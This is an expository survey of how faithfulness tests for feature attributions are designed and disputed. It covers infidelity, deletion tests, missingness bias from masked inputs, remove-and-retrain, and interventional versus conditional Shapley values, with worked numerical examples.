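The scores in this formula are rates, meaning output change per unit of input. An example from Ancona and colleagues shows how a rate differs from a contribution. Someone's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times a first investment of $100,000 plus 10 times a second investment of $1,000. The second investment looks more important by its rate, but the first contributes more to the total, $105,000 compared with $10,000. Multiplying a rate by the feature's distance from the baseline converts it to a contribution. Yeh and colleagues compare the two kinds of score separately.

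Some methods produce scores on an arbitrary scale, which would ruin their infidelity for an uninteresting reason. Yeh and colleagues therefore multiply each attribution by the constant that suits it best before scoring it. Gevaert and colleagues write this constant out as

β = E[Iᵀφ × (f(x) − f(x − I))] / E[(Iᵀφ)²]

After this step, infidelity, like correlation, doesn't depend on the overall scale of the scores. It still depends on the ratios between them, and adding a constant to all of them changes the result. For example, the attributions (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) and (100, 2, 1) have identical deletion curves, but in the three-feature model, with one randomly chosen feature removed at a time, their rescaled infidelities are about 0.0025 and 0.015. The second is six times as large because those attributions make A fifty times as important as B, when the actual ratio is 2.5.

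### The attribution with the lowest infidelity

Infidelity is a squared error, so ordinary calculus gives the attribution that minimises it. Write Δ(I) for the actual change f(x) − f(x − I). Setting the derivative with respect to φ to zero gives

E[I(Iᵀφ − Δ(I))] = 0, so E[IIᵀ]φ = E[IΔ(I)]

where IIᵀ is the square table of all products IᵢIⱼ. If the average of this table has an inverse, there is exactly one solution:

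φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[IΔ(I)]

This is the formula for a least-squares fit of a linear model to the output changes, which is also close to how LIME works.

The link to integrated gradients comes from rewriting Δ(I). Let G(I) be the average gradient along the straight line from x − I to x. This is integrated gradients before the final multiplication by the distance travelled. Completeness then gives Δ(I) = IᵀG(I), and substituting this into the solution gives

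φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[IIᵀG(I)]

The best attribution is thus a weighted average of integrated gradients from many starting points. Yeh and colleagues compare it to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. The best attribution instead uses the matrices IIᵀ as weights, so larger perturbations count more.

With one feature, the formula reduces to E[I²G(I)] / E[I²]. For the curve that rises to 1 and then stays flat, suppose the tester starts at x = 2 and steps down by 2 half the time and by 0.5 the other half. The large step lowers the output by 1, an average slope of 0.5. The small step stays on the flat part, where the slope is 0. The slopes average 0.25, but the formula weights each one by the square of its step size, so the large step gets 16 times the weight and the best score is about 0.47.

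If the tester instead takes only steps smaller than 1, the output never changes, so the best attribution score is 0, which is also the gradient.

### The tester's choice of perturbation

The same dependence appears with several features. In the three-feature model, the scores (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) have an infidelity of zero if the tester removes one feature at a time. If the tester removes random pairs instead, the scores (0.45, 0.25, 0.15) have an infidelity of zero. Each list correctly describes how the model's output changes under its own type of removal, and has a lower infidelity than the other list on that test.

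Yeh and colleagues show that several familiar attributions are optimal in this sense, each for its own perturbation:

| Perturbation | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A vanishingly small change to one feature | The gradient |
| One feature set to zero | Leave-one-out |
| Random sets of features set to zero, with set sizes weighted as in SHAP | The Shapley value |
| The whole input replaced by one fixed baseline | Any attribution that satisfies completeness |

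The gradient matches the optimal rates themselves, while the other attributions match those rates multiplied by the change in each feature. The last row has many optimal solutions because a single fixed perturbation constrains only one weighted sum of the rates, and the matrix IIᵀ then has no inverse.

A ranking of attribution methods by infidelity therefore depends partly on how closely each method's definition of removing a feature matches the tester's. The measure is still useful to someone who wants to know, for example, how a classifier responds to losing a patch of the image, because they can test with patches. But low infidelity means little unless the distribution of perturbations is reported with it, and a researcher who picks the distribution after designing a method can make almost any method rank first.

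Yeh and colleagues used the formula to design new attributions. One of them, Square, minimises infidelity when the perturbation blanks a randomly placed square. They chose squares because removing scattered pixels loses little information while the surrounding pixels remain. On large photographs, Square had an infidelity of 0.04, compared with 0.24 for integrated gradients and 0.25 for the gradient multiplied by the input. They note that this is expected, since the test used the perturbation Square was designed for. When they switched to SHAP's perturbation, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

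The ranking of the other methods is more informative, because none of them was fitted to the squares. Guided backpropagation came second with a score of 0.15, yet its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers. If that result is a fair criticism of the method, then an attribution can beat integrated gradients on infidelity without depending closely on what the network has learned.

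They also ran a small experiment with 16 participants. Each picture showed a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One model relied only on the image and another only on the caption, and the participants had to tell from the heat maps which half a model was using.

| Attribution | Infidelity | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
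| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Optimal for removing either half | 0.00 | 88% |

Accuracy rises as infidelity falls, but accuracy with the first three methods is close to chance. The fourth was optimised for removing exactly the halves that participants had to choose between, so it was designed to answer the question they were asked. The experiment is good evidence for matching the perturbation to the question, but weaker evidence that infidelity predicts usefulness in general.

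The "sensitivity" in the paper's title is the largest change in the attribution when the input changes slightly, and is unrelated to sensitivity-n. Lower is better, but an attribution that is the same for every input gets a perfect score, so Yeh and colleagues use this measure only alongside infidelity. On handwritten digits, averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input cut its sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84, although heavier smoothing raised the infidelity again. Sundararajan and colleagues use "sensitivity" for a different idea, the rule that a feature must get a non-zero score if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs.

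### When the tests disagree

Infidelity and a deletion test can also rank the same attributions differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so the scores (12, 3, 2, 1) have an infidelity of zero for single removals. The scores (2, 1, 4, 3) have a worse infidelity of 28. But features 3 and 4 are substitutes, and removing both lowers the output by 19, while removing features 1 and 2 lowers it by only 14. A test that deletes the two highest-scoring features together therefore ranks the second attribution higher.

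Part of this reversal comes from running infidelity only on single removals. If the tester also removed pairs, the dependence on features 3 and 4 would affect the score. Even then, four numbers could not match all the single and joint effects, so the tester would still have to decide which effects matter more.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test should depend on how the explanation will be used, and they take credit decisions as their example. A US lender that turns down an application must state the "principal reasons". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley value, with an approved applicant's profile as the baseline. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to choosing the set of reasons that scores highest on a variant of faithfulness correlation. If the four features above were reasons for a refusal, the lender could tell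 the applicant about the first two or the last two, depending on which test it used to choose them.

### The model still sees altered inputs

Like deletion curves, infidelity and sensitivity-n require running the network on inputs that are not in the data. The largest sets in sensitivity-n blank about 80% of the features, which reduces a photograph to scattered specks on a flat background. If the network responds to the speckle itself, that response is included in the output change and can make the attribution scores look better or worse.

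Infidelity can more easily avoid this, because the perturbation can be small random noise added to every feature, which changes the input less than blanking does. Zhu and colleagues found that an automatic detector had more trouble distinguishing ordinary photographs from infidelity's inputs than from the inputs used in deletion and insertion tests. But in the "noisy baseline" version of infidelity, as Gevaert and colleagues run it, the perturbation replaces the whole image with random noise, so the network's output on the original image is compared with its output on pure noise.

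Small perturbations also have a drawback. On the flat part of the curve, they made zero the best score for a feature that matters. They show how the model responds near the input, but a tester who wants to know what happens when a feature is absent has to make changes large enough to remove it.

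## The objection that masked inputs are out of distribution

Deletion curves, infidelity and sensitivity-n all judge a feature by how the output changes when something else takes its place. The objection is that part of this change may have nothing to do with the feature. The argument has four steps:

1. Masking does two things at once. It takes information away, and it presents the model with a strange input, such as a photograph full of grey holes.
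2. Training did not settle how the model responds to strange inputs, so the strangeness alone may move the output.
3. The test records only the total change in the output.
4. A good score may therefore reflect the strangeness of the masked inputs instead of the importance of the features.

A deletion test records only the total change in the model's output, and most models are trained on whole inputs, so masked inputs are unlike their training data. Training on whole inputs doesn't settle how a model will respond to masked ones, but the response isn't necessarily wrong, since a network can respond sensibly to inputs unlike any it trained on. The objection shows that a deletion score could mislead, and only experiments can show how often it does.

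The best-known form of the objection comes from Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Machine learning usually assumes that test data come from the same distribution as training data, and deletion tests break that assumption. They argue that when accuracy falls, it is unclear whether the removed pixels were informative or the altered images were too unlike the training data. In their view, a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way.

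They supported this with an experiment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of the unaltered test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks of the same design, trained on photographs with 90% of the pixels replaced in this way, reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels evidently held enough information to classify most of the photographs. In their proposed test, remove and retrain (ROAR), they therefore mask the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image, train a new network on the masked images and measure how far accuracy falls.

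However, the gap between 0.5% and 63.53% may overstate the effect of the masked images being out of distribution. The original network may depend on fine textures that scattered grey pixels destroy, while the retrained networks may have learned to use other features, such as broad areas of colour. If so, the original network lost the information it used, even though enough remained for a different network.

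### Whether one fixed model leaves any ambiguity

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that testers should avoid out-of-distribution inputs, but they think the usual reason is inadequate. For a single trained model, they write, "there is no ambiguity about what causes a drop in model confidence". The tester replaced the features, and that changed the prediction. The output might well have fallen less if the training data had included similar masked inputs, but training on that data would have produced a different model.

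Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, object similarly to retraining. They share the worry that masked images produce unreliable predictions, but point out that remove and retrain swaps this mismatch for another, because it tests a different model from the one that needed explaining.

Hooker and colleagues demonstrated this problem on artificial data. Each data point has 16 features. Only four carry a signal about the label, and all 16 share a noise term roughly ten times as large as the signal. They fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so this ranking scored well even though it was completely wrong about which features were informative. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone.

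However, a linear model fitted to such data has a good reason to use the uninformative features, because they help it cancel the noise. A version with two features makes this easier to see:

x₁ = signal + noise, x₂ = noise, f(x) = x₁ − x₂ = signal

The feature x₂ contains no information about the label by itself, but setting it to zero brings the noise back and ruins the predictions. The fall in accuracy is therefore a correct result, since the model does use x₂. In the 16-feature data, a retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four informative features. The demonstration shows that the tests with and without retraining measure different things, but it does not show that out-of-distribution inputs made the test without retraining give a wrong result.

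Hase and colleagues' challenge is therefore effective against asking what would have happened if the model had trained on masked inputs. It is less effective against asking whether the same model's output would have changed as much if the tester had removed the same pixels in another way. If black and white squares over the same pixels change the output differently, as in the example of the black and white cats, the difference must come from what the squares add. The tester can find this out without retraining, but can't tell from this comparison how much of the change comes from lost information alone, because neither colour is neutral.

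### What people take a score to mean

Hase and colleagues offer their own argument against OOD inputs, based on an idea from Jacovi and Goldberg. An explanation is socially misaligned if it conveys a different kind of information from the kind people expect. Hase and colleagues suggest that people expect an attribution to reflect how the model learned to treat features as evidence for or against a decision. People don't expect it to depend on the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training data, or on the model's prior, the leanings its design gives it before training. Training data limit the influence of both on familiar inputs, but the model was not trained on masked inputs, so the seed and the prior have more influence on its output for them, and therefore on the score.

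One example is a classifier that labels single words as positive or negative. Its designers train BERT, a widely used language model, on a sentiment dictionary. To explain a prediction, they replace the word with a mask token and see how the output changes. Since each input is one word, every masked input is the same, and every explanation depends on the model's output for the mask token. The dictionary has no entry for that token, so the classifier cannot have learned from the dictionary whether the token is positive or negative.

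Suppose the classifier gives "delightful" a 0.98 probability of being positive. If it happens to give the mask token 0.90 after training, masking the word lowers the output by only 0.08, and "delightful" looks unimportant. If a classifier trained with another seed gives the token 0.20, the drop is 0.78. The two classifiers could still label every word in the dictionary identically.

The same reasoning applies to tests of attributions, since they use the same masked outputs. Hase and colleagues also found that scores were often better for ordinary text classifiers than for classifiers trained on masked text, apparently because strange inputs push a model's confidence towards 0 or 1 more easily.

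A critic could raise Hase and colleagues' own challenge against this argument. A different seed produces a different model, so for one fixed model the seed is fixed as well. Their best reply is that people want to know what the model learned, so it matters whether a response came from the data or from chance. Even then, masked and ordinary inputs differ only in how much the seed matters, since it also affects predictions on ordinary inputs, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge.

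Some evidence suggests that seeds matter in practice. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, cite earlier work in which text classifiers with the same design and comparable accuracy, but different starting weights, got very different faithfulness scores. But equally accurate classifiers may rely on different words, in which case their scores should differ.

The argument also depends on what the test is meant to find out. An engineer who wants to know how a classifier will handle blank fields in a form is interested in the response that Hase and colleagues want to exclude, so the score is not misaligned for that engineer.

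### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found direct evidence that masking itself systematically shifts a model's predictions, even when the masked features are irrelevant. They call this effect missingness bias. In one example, ResNet-50 correctly labelled a photograph of a flatworm. After they blacked out parts of the photograph, the model labelled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which parts they had covered.

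To measure the effect, they blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches in 10,000 ImageNet photographs, one after another. They used three orders: random, most to least relevant, and least to most relevant, with relevance taken from a ResNet-50 heat map. For comparison, they used a vision transformer, a type of network that can leave patches out altogether.

One of their measures is the entropy of the predicted classes:

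H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of photographs that the model assigns to class c. Entropy is highest when the predictions are spread evenly over the classes, as they roughly were for the unaltered photographs. When Jain and colleagues blacked out a random half of each photograph, ResNet-50's predictions piled up on a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", and the entropy fell sharply. The transformer's predictions stayed close to even.

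Lost information could explain why a network makes more mistakes, but it is hard to see why it would make the network predict "crossword puzzle" more often. A grid with black squares looks like a crossword puzzle, and the network is responding to that pattern as it might to any other visible object. This result comes from a single trained network, so Hase and colleagues' challenge does not apply to it.

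Jain and colleagues also counted how often the predicted label changed. ResNet-50's labels changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were masked first. They then measured how close each new label was to the original in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Once they had masked a quarter of the image, ResNet-50's new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones. The transformer's labels stayed the same under more masking, and when they changed, the new labels were usually related to the original ones.

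The order of removal is a weak point in this evidence, because the heat map that ranked the patches is itself an attribution and may be wrong about which patches ResNet-50 uses. Jain and colleagues describe it as a rough heuristic. In another experiment, they used human annotations instead, covering the people in 21,634 photographs and checking whether each model still recognised the other objects. Again, ResNet-50's predictions changed more than the transformer's. Some change would be reasonable here, though, since a person swinging an arm is evidence of a tennis racket.

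Masking with average colours, random colours or random noise produced a bias similar to that from masking with black. Blurring the patches, which hides them only partly, reduced the bias but did not remove it. Very large patches also reduced the bias.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, express missingness bias as a single number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class frequencies on masked and unmasked inputs:

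Bias(f) = Σ_c q_c log(q_c / p_c)

Here p_c is the share of unmasked inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q_c is the share of masked inputs. Suppose a model finds a tumour in 50% of whole brain scans but in only 10% of masked ones. Its bias, using natural logarithms, is

0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.37

If the frequencies don't change, the bias is zero.

This number can be low even when masking causes many errors, because opposite errors cancel out. If masking changes 20 predictions from tumour to healthy and 20 from healthy to tumour, the frequencies stay the same and the measured bias is zero. The number can also be high when the model is behaving correctly, because a model should find fewer tumours once the mask covers them. Sridhar and colleagues address this second problem in a test on brain scans, where masking regions away from the tumour still shifted predictions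 towards "healthy". The shift persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, which were the most likely to contain a tumour.

They also found that a simple correction often removes most of the bias. They leave the network unchanged and pass its raw class scores z through a linear formula, Wz + b, which they fit so that the prediction for a masked input matches the network's own prediction for the whole input. On one of three collections of medical images, this lowered the bias from 0.170 to 0.009. If a linear formula can undo so much of the effect, masking must have shifted the class scores in a fairly regular way, without destroying the information that separates the classes. This supports the original objection because it suggests that much of the change came from something other than lost information. It doesn't prove the objection, because the corrected network is strictly a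 different model and the formula was fitted to make masked predictions agree with unmasked ones.

Missingness bias also affects the attributions themselves. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different mask colours and compared the highest-scoring patches for each of the 28 colour pairs. The patches agreed only slightly more than they would for random attributions. All eight colours hide the same pixels completely and the network stayed the same, so the disagreement came largely from the colours.

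### Whether the error cancels out

A defender of deletion tests could accept this objection and still trust the tests to compare attribution methods. If the tests use the same removal operator for every method, the distribution shift might lower all the curves by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

To see what this requires, write the drop in output after masking a set of pixels S as L(S) + E(S), where L is the effect of the lost information and E is the effect of the strangeness. If methods A and B remove the sets S_A and S_B, the difference between their drops is

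[L(S_A) − L(S_B)] + [E(S_A) − E(S_B)]

The error cancels only if E is the same for both sets. Suppose A removes a compact block, with L = 0.30 and E = 0.05, and B removes the same number of scattered pixels, with L = 0.10 and E = 0.35. The total drop is 0.35 for A and 0.45 for B, so B scores higher even though the pixels A removed were more important. Nobody can observe L and E separately, but a tester can remove pixels at random and see whether the shape of the mask affects the drop.

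Wang and Wang did this in the experiment where small patches lowered the prediction faster than large ones. They used six patch sizes, from single pixels to 32-by-32 squares. They chose the patches at random, so a better ranking cannot explain the difference. The small patches probably didn't remove more information either, since the neighbours of a missing pixel usually reveal its colour. The effect of strangeness therefore seems to depend on the mask's shape as well as its area.

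*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, shows how this can distort a comparison. They ran pixel flipping on ImageNet photographs, replacing pixels with zeros and then with random noise, and included random masking as a control. Early in the test, random masking lowered the class score faster than several established methods, including Grad-CAM, which produces smooth, coarse heat maps. Among the established methods, the gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, which all give scattered maps, consistently beat Grad-CAM and two other methods whose highest-scoring pixels lie next to each other.

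The random control makes it doubtful that this split means the methods with scattered maps are more faithful, because random masks are also scattered and contain no information about the model.

They then combined the two kinds of mask by taking the pixels that Grad-CAM scored highest, about 30% to 60% of each photograph, and masking random subsets of them. These masks lowered the output faster than either Grad-CAM's own order or fully random masking. So Grad-CAM had found pixels that mattered, and scattering the mask improved its score further.

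The advantage over plain Grad-CAM was largest when about half of the chosen pixels were masked, as one would expect if speckle is the cause. When a random fraction p of the pixels in a region is masked, the chance that exactly one of two neighbours is masked is 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. As p approaches 1, the region becomes a solid block and the result becomes the same as for Grad-CAM.

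Insertion has a similar problem. It starts from an out-of-distribution image and, as *Back to the Baseline* points out, favours the methods that bring the image back into distribution in the fewest steps.

Even an error that affects every method equally can ruin a comparison, because the output can only fall so far. Jain and colleagues masked the top-scoring patches according to four attributions for ResNet-50:

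- LIME scores for the network itself
- LIME scores for an identical network trained with a different seed
- LIME scores for the vision transformer
- random scores

All four sets of scores changed the predicted labels at about the same rate. Masking disrupted the network's predictions so quickly that the order in which patches were removed hardly mattered. In the same test on the transformer, with patches left out instead of blacked out, its own LIME scores did best, followed by those from the transformer with a different seed. The scores from ResNet-50 and the random scores changed few labels. The LIME scores for ResNet-50 may also have been poor, since LIME itself relies on masking, but that would not explain why random scores did equally well.

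### Text classifiers and adversarial attacks

Crothers and colleagues studied the problem in text by comparing classifiers built on BERT with classifiers built on RoBERTa, a later version of the same design. They scored the words with integrated gradients and replaced them with an unknown-word token, highest score first, until the predicted label changed. Their measure, fidelity, is one minus the average fraction of words replaced, so it is high when replacing a few words changes the label. If the label never changes, the text counts as fully masked.

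In the table, the first number in each pair is for BERT and the second for RoBERTa. Macro F1 measures accuracy, giving every class equal weight.

| Texts | Macro F1 | Fidelity | Label never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.0 / 92.0 | 49.1 / 45.5 | 35.0% / 35.5% |
| Wikipedia comments (toxic or not) | 90.3 / 90.7 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 9.0% / 86.0% |
| News-site comments (toxic or not) | 83.6 / 83.0 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 88.0% / 94.0% |
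| Tweets about climate change | 65.0 / 74.6 | 67.8 / 72.2 | 5.5% / 14.0% |

The result is clearest for the Wikipedia comments. The two classifiers were almost equally accurate, but removing words changed BERT's label for 91% of the comments and RoBERTa's for only 14%. About nine in ten comments in this dataset are not toxic, and removing words from a harmless comment is very unlikely to make it toxic. BERT must therefore have labelled many harmless comments toxic once enough words were missing. These label changes give BERT the higher fidelity score, although RoBERTa's behaviour is more sensible.

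Masked texts also had unusual representations inside the networks. Crothers and colleagues found that these representations moved further from those of the original texts as more words were masked. For film reviews, which averaged about 12 tokens (words or pieces of words), masking two tokens was enough to produce representations far from those of ordinary reviews. Longer texts changed less with each masked word, but the test had to mask more words. For the Wikipedia comments, it masked an average of 69.6% of the words for BERT and 88.2% for RoBERTa.

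One review contained the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words", which the classifier rated 99% positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered this to 72%. Masking "The" and "and" as well raised it to 95%, although only "words" was left. A deletion curve for this phrase would fall and then rise, and the rise can hardly be due to evidence in the text.

Crothers and colleagues also compare this kind of masking to an adversarial attack, a small change to an input that makes a model give a wrong answer while the right answer stays the same. In their example, a classifier correctly labelled a report about Venezuela preparing for a recall vote on its president as world news. An attack that replaced "vote" with "election" changed the label to business news, and so did masking "vote", the word with the highest attribution score. The report was still world news in both cases,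 so masking the word had made the classifier give a wrong answer, just as the attack had. A model that resists such attacks would get a lower fidelity score.

Crothers and colleagues conclude that these scores should not be used to decide which of two models is easier to interpret, but that they remain meaningful for comparing explanations of the same model. The comparison with attacks supports that distinction, because it is a good reason not to treat a rapid change of label as a virtue in a model but a weaker reason to doubt the attribution. The classifier's label did depend on the word "vote", so an attribution that ranks "vote" first is right about that, even if the dependence is unreasonable. The results for scattered and compact masks cast more doubt on comparisons within a single model, because there the unfamiliar inputs can favour one attribution method over another.

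## Explaining the model or explaining the data

The out-of-distribution objection assumes that a good test should exclude a model's responses to impossible inputs. Some researchers reject this assumption and argue that an attribution should describe how the model responds when someone changes one of its inputs, whether or not the changed input could occur. The two sides have mostly argued about tabular data and Shapley values, because each side can state precisely what it wants in those settings.

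### Two ways to average over a removed feature

Suppose a medical model takes a patient's sex and pregnancy status, and a tester removes pregnancy status by averaging the output over values drawn from other patients. If the draws ignore the patient's sex, the model has to make predictions for pregnant men. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, use this example to argue against such tests. (This is Giles Hooker, a statistician who had no part in remove and retrain.)

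Let S be the features that stay, with values x_S, and let R be the features that the tester removes. The two kinds of removal give the model these outputs:

Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

Conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

The first line draws the removed values from the data as a whole, while the second draws them only from cases that share the values x_S. If the features are independent, the two are equal. Many papers call the first "marginal" or "off-manifold" and the second "observational" or "on-manifold", where the manifold is the region of inputs that real data occupy. Zeros, grey squares and column averages also don't depend on the features that stay, so most deletion tests are interventional in this sense.

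Covert and colleagues describe every removal-based method by three choices: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it tracks, and how it summarises the results. Occlusion replaces patches with a constant and tracks one prediction, while a permutation test shuffles a column across the rows and tracks the model's error over the whole dataset. Both score features by removing them one at a time. The three choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues made more than 60 new methods by recombining them. The dispute is about how to remove features, so it affects Shapley values, leave-one-out scores and deletion curves alike.

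### A feature that copies another

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through the simplest case. The model is f(a, b) = a. In the data, a is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and b always equals a. For the input a = b = 1, the outputs are:

| Features kept | None | a | b | a, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional removal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
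| Conditional removal | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rows differ only when b is kept and a is removed. Interventional removal draws a from all the data, so half the draws produce the impossible input (0, 1). Conditional removal draws a only from data with b = 1, where a is always 1.

The prediction is 0.5 above the average, and the Shapley values divide this 0.5 between the features. With interventional removal, revealing b never changes the output, so a gets 0.5 and b gets 0. With conditional removal, whichever feature is revealed first raises the output from 0.5 to 1, and revealing the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25, although the model does not use b.

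Covert and colleagues favor conditional removal, arguing that only this choice is consistent with the axioms of probability. In the table, for example, the model outputs 1 for every row in which b = 1, so someone who knows only that b = 1 should expect an output of 1. Interventional removal gives 0.5, which is an error if v(S) is meant to be a forecast from partial information, but not if it is meant to be the result of an experiment on the program.

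### The case for changing inputs freely

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a real person's features from the numbers entered into the program. Entering 1 for b doesn't change a, even though observing b = 1 in a person tells us something about a. The causal effect of an input on the output is the effect of entering it, which the interventional formula gives. This argument requires no assumptions about how the features influence each other in the world, because it concerns only the step from the program's inputs to its output.

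Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but their software used interventional ones as an easier approximation. Other researchers then set out to bring the software closer to the definition. This also worried Janzing and colleagues, who think the approximation was right and the definition was wrong.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) collected odd results from conditional removal. They trained a linear model on ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the measurements, but conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven.

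The scores can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose f = 100x + y, with three equally common rows: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y always raises the output, but the conditional score of y falls from about 16 for the input (1, 0) to about −8 for (1, 1). This happens because y = 0 occurs only alongside x = 1, so learning that y = 0 raises the expected output, and the score credits that increase to y.

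Their complaint that conditional scores fail linearity seems weaker. Linearity is the rule that the scores for a sum of two models should equal the sum of the two models' scores. In their example, the models are y² and x. The feature y gets 22.5 for the first model and 0 for the second, but 13.25 for the sum. This happens because they explain y² using only y, and x using only x. If both explanations cover both features, y gets 11.25 and 2, which add up to 13.25. The example still shows that conditional scores depend on which features the explainer chooses to list, which is awkward.

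Conditional removal is also hard to carry out. If a row of continuous measurements shares no exact value with any other row, fixing any one feature leaves only that row. Whichever feature is fixed first then gets all the credit, so on average every feature gets the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi found that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Treating nearby values as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close values must be to count as matches.

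Some researchers prefer to replace removed features with the values of a single chosen baseline. For a rejected loan applicant, the baseline could use the applicant's own age, so that the explanation attributes the rejection only to features the applicant can change.

### The case for staying on the data

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, were among those who tried to bring the SHAP software closer to its definition. They treat v(S) as a forecast of the model's output from only the values in S, so they use the conditional expectation, which is the forecast with the smallest squared error. They estimate it by fitting a multivariate normal distribution to the data, or by giving more weight to training rows that resemble the input. In simulations with three correlated features and a linear model, all their alternatives were more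 accurate than the original software once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

Accuracy here means closeness to the conditional Shapley value, which Aas and colleagues call the true one. Janzing and colleagues ran similar experiments and found the reverse, but they measured error against the coefficient times the feature's difference from its average, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the interventional Shapley value for a linear model. Each experiment therefore shows that a method built to estimate one of these values does so more accurately than a method built for the other, but neither can settle which value is the right one to estimate.

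Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, give arguments that assume the answer less directly. One is that many different formulas behave identically on real data. In the duplicated-feature example, b always equals a, so g(a, b) = 11a − 10b gives the same output as f(a, b) = a on every row. Conditional Shapley values are 0.25 and 0.25 for both models, while interventional values for g are 5.5 and −5. Frye and colleagues think that models that behave the same on the data should get the same explanation.

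A defender of interventional scores could answer that g is a different program from f. If a and b are readings from two copies of a sensor and one copy fails, f's output may stay the same while g's changes by 10 or more. The interventional scores reveal this risk and the conditional scores do not, but the risk exists only if the two readings can differ.

Frye and colleagues also show that the difference matters for fairness. They trained a network on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalising any change in output when only the recorded sex changed. The two networks made the same prediction on over 98.5% of the data. The interventional score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores stayed similar.

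Both scores are correct. The new network hardly reacts to the sex column, but its predictions still follow sex about as closely as before because other columns carry the same information. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that crediting an unused feature in such a case would lead an auditor to believe the model is sensitive to it. An auditor therefore has to decide whether the rule forbids using the column or forbids decisions that follow sex. Even in the second case, a high conditional score shows only that the predictions are related to sex, not which columns are responsible.

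Their best evidence comes from an outlier detector. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features took the opposite value from the rest. The detector classified every point correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to those five features. Interventional Shapley values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level tested. Conditional values failed far less often.

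Interventional removal joins part of one row to part of another, and a row that combines zeros from one with ones from the other is itself an outlier. The test therefore creates the kind of input the detector is meant to find, much as masking part of an image with a black square adds evidence for "black cat". Defenders of interventional removal can still argue that the scores describe the detector's response to spliced rows. That seems true, but it is probably not something anyone wants to know.

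### What flexible models do where there is no data

Hooker and Mentch explain why interventional tests go wrong with some models and not others. They study permutation importance, which is the increase in a model's error after shuffling one column of the data. In one simulation, the outcome depended on x₁ alone, and x₂ was strongly correlated with x₁. They trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. No training points combined a high x₁ with a low x₂, so each tree's prediction there was the average outcome from whichever populated region its splits happened to group with that combination. The forest's prediction there therefore depended on x₂ as well as x₁. Shuffling x₂ moves many rows into empty regions like this one, which makes x₂ look important.

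When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on such data, they found a different problem. The networks disagreed more on inputs further from the training points, which supports Hase and colleagues' argument that the random seed affects predictions more when inputs are unfamiliar. Linear models had neither problem, because a straight line continues the same way everywhere.

In a larger simulation, five of ten features had equal effects on the outcome. When two of the five were highly correlated, forests and networks ranked that pair above the other three. A forest may respond to x₂ in the corners of the feature space that contain no data, so the score is not exactly false about the forest. But it is misleading about the outcome and about how the forest behaves on rows it is likely to be given.

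They recommend shuffling a feature only among values that are plausible given the other features, or retraining the model without it. Seven years later, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues make the same complaint in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) and propose further ways to restrict the shuffling.

These remedies change what the score means. For a linear model, a feature's conditional importance is proportional to its squared coefficient times the variance that remains once the other features are known. A feature that the others predict perfectly therefore has zero conditional importance, however large its coefficient.

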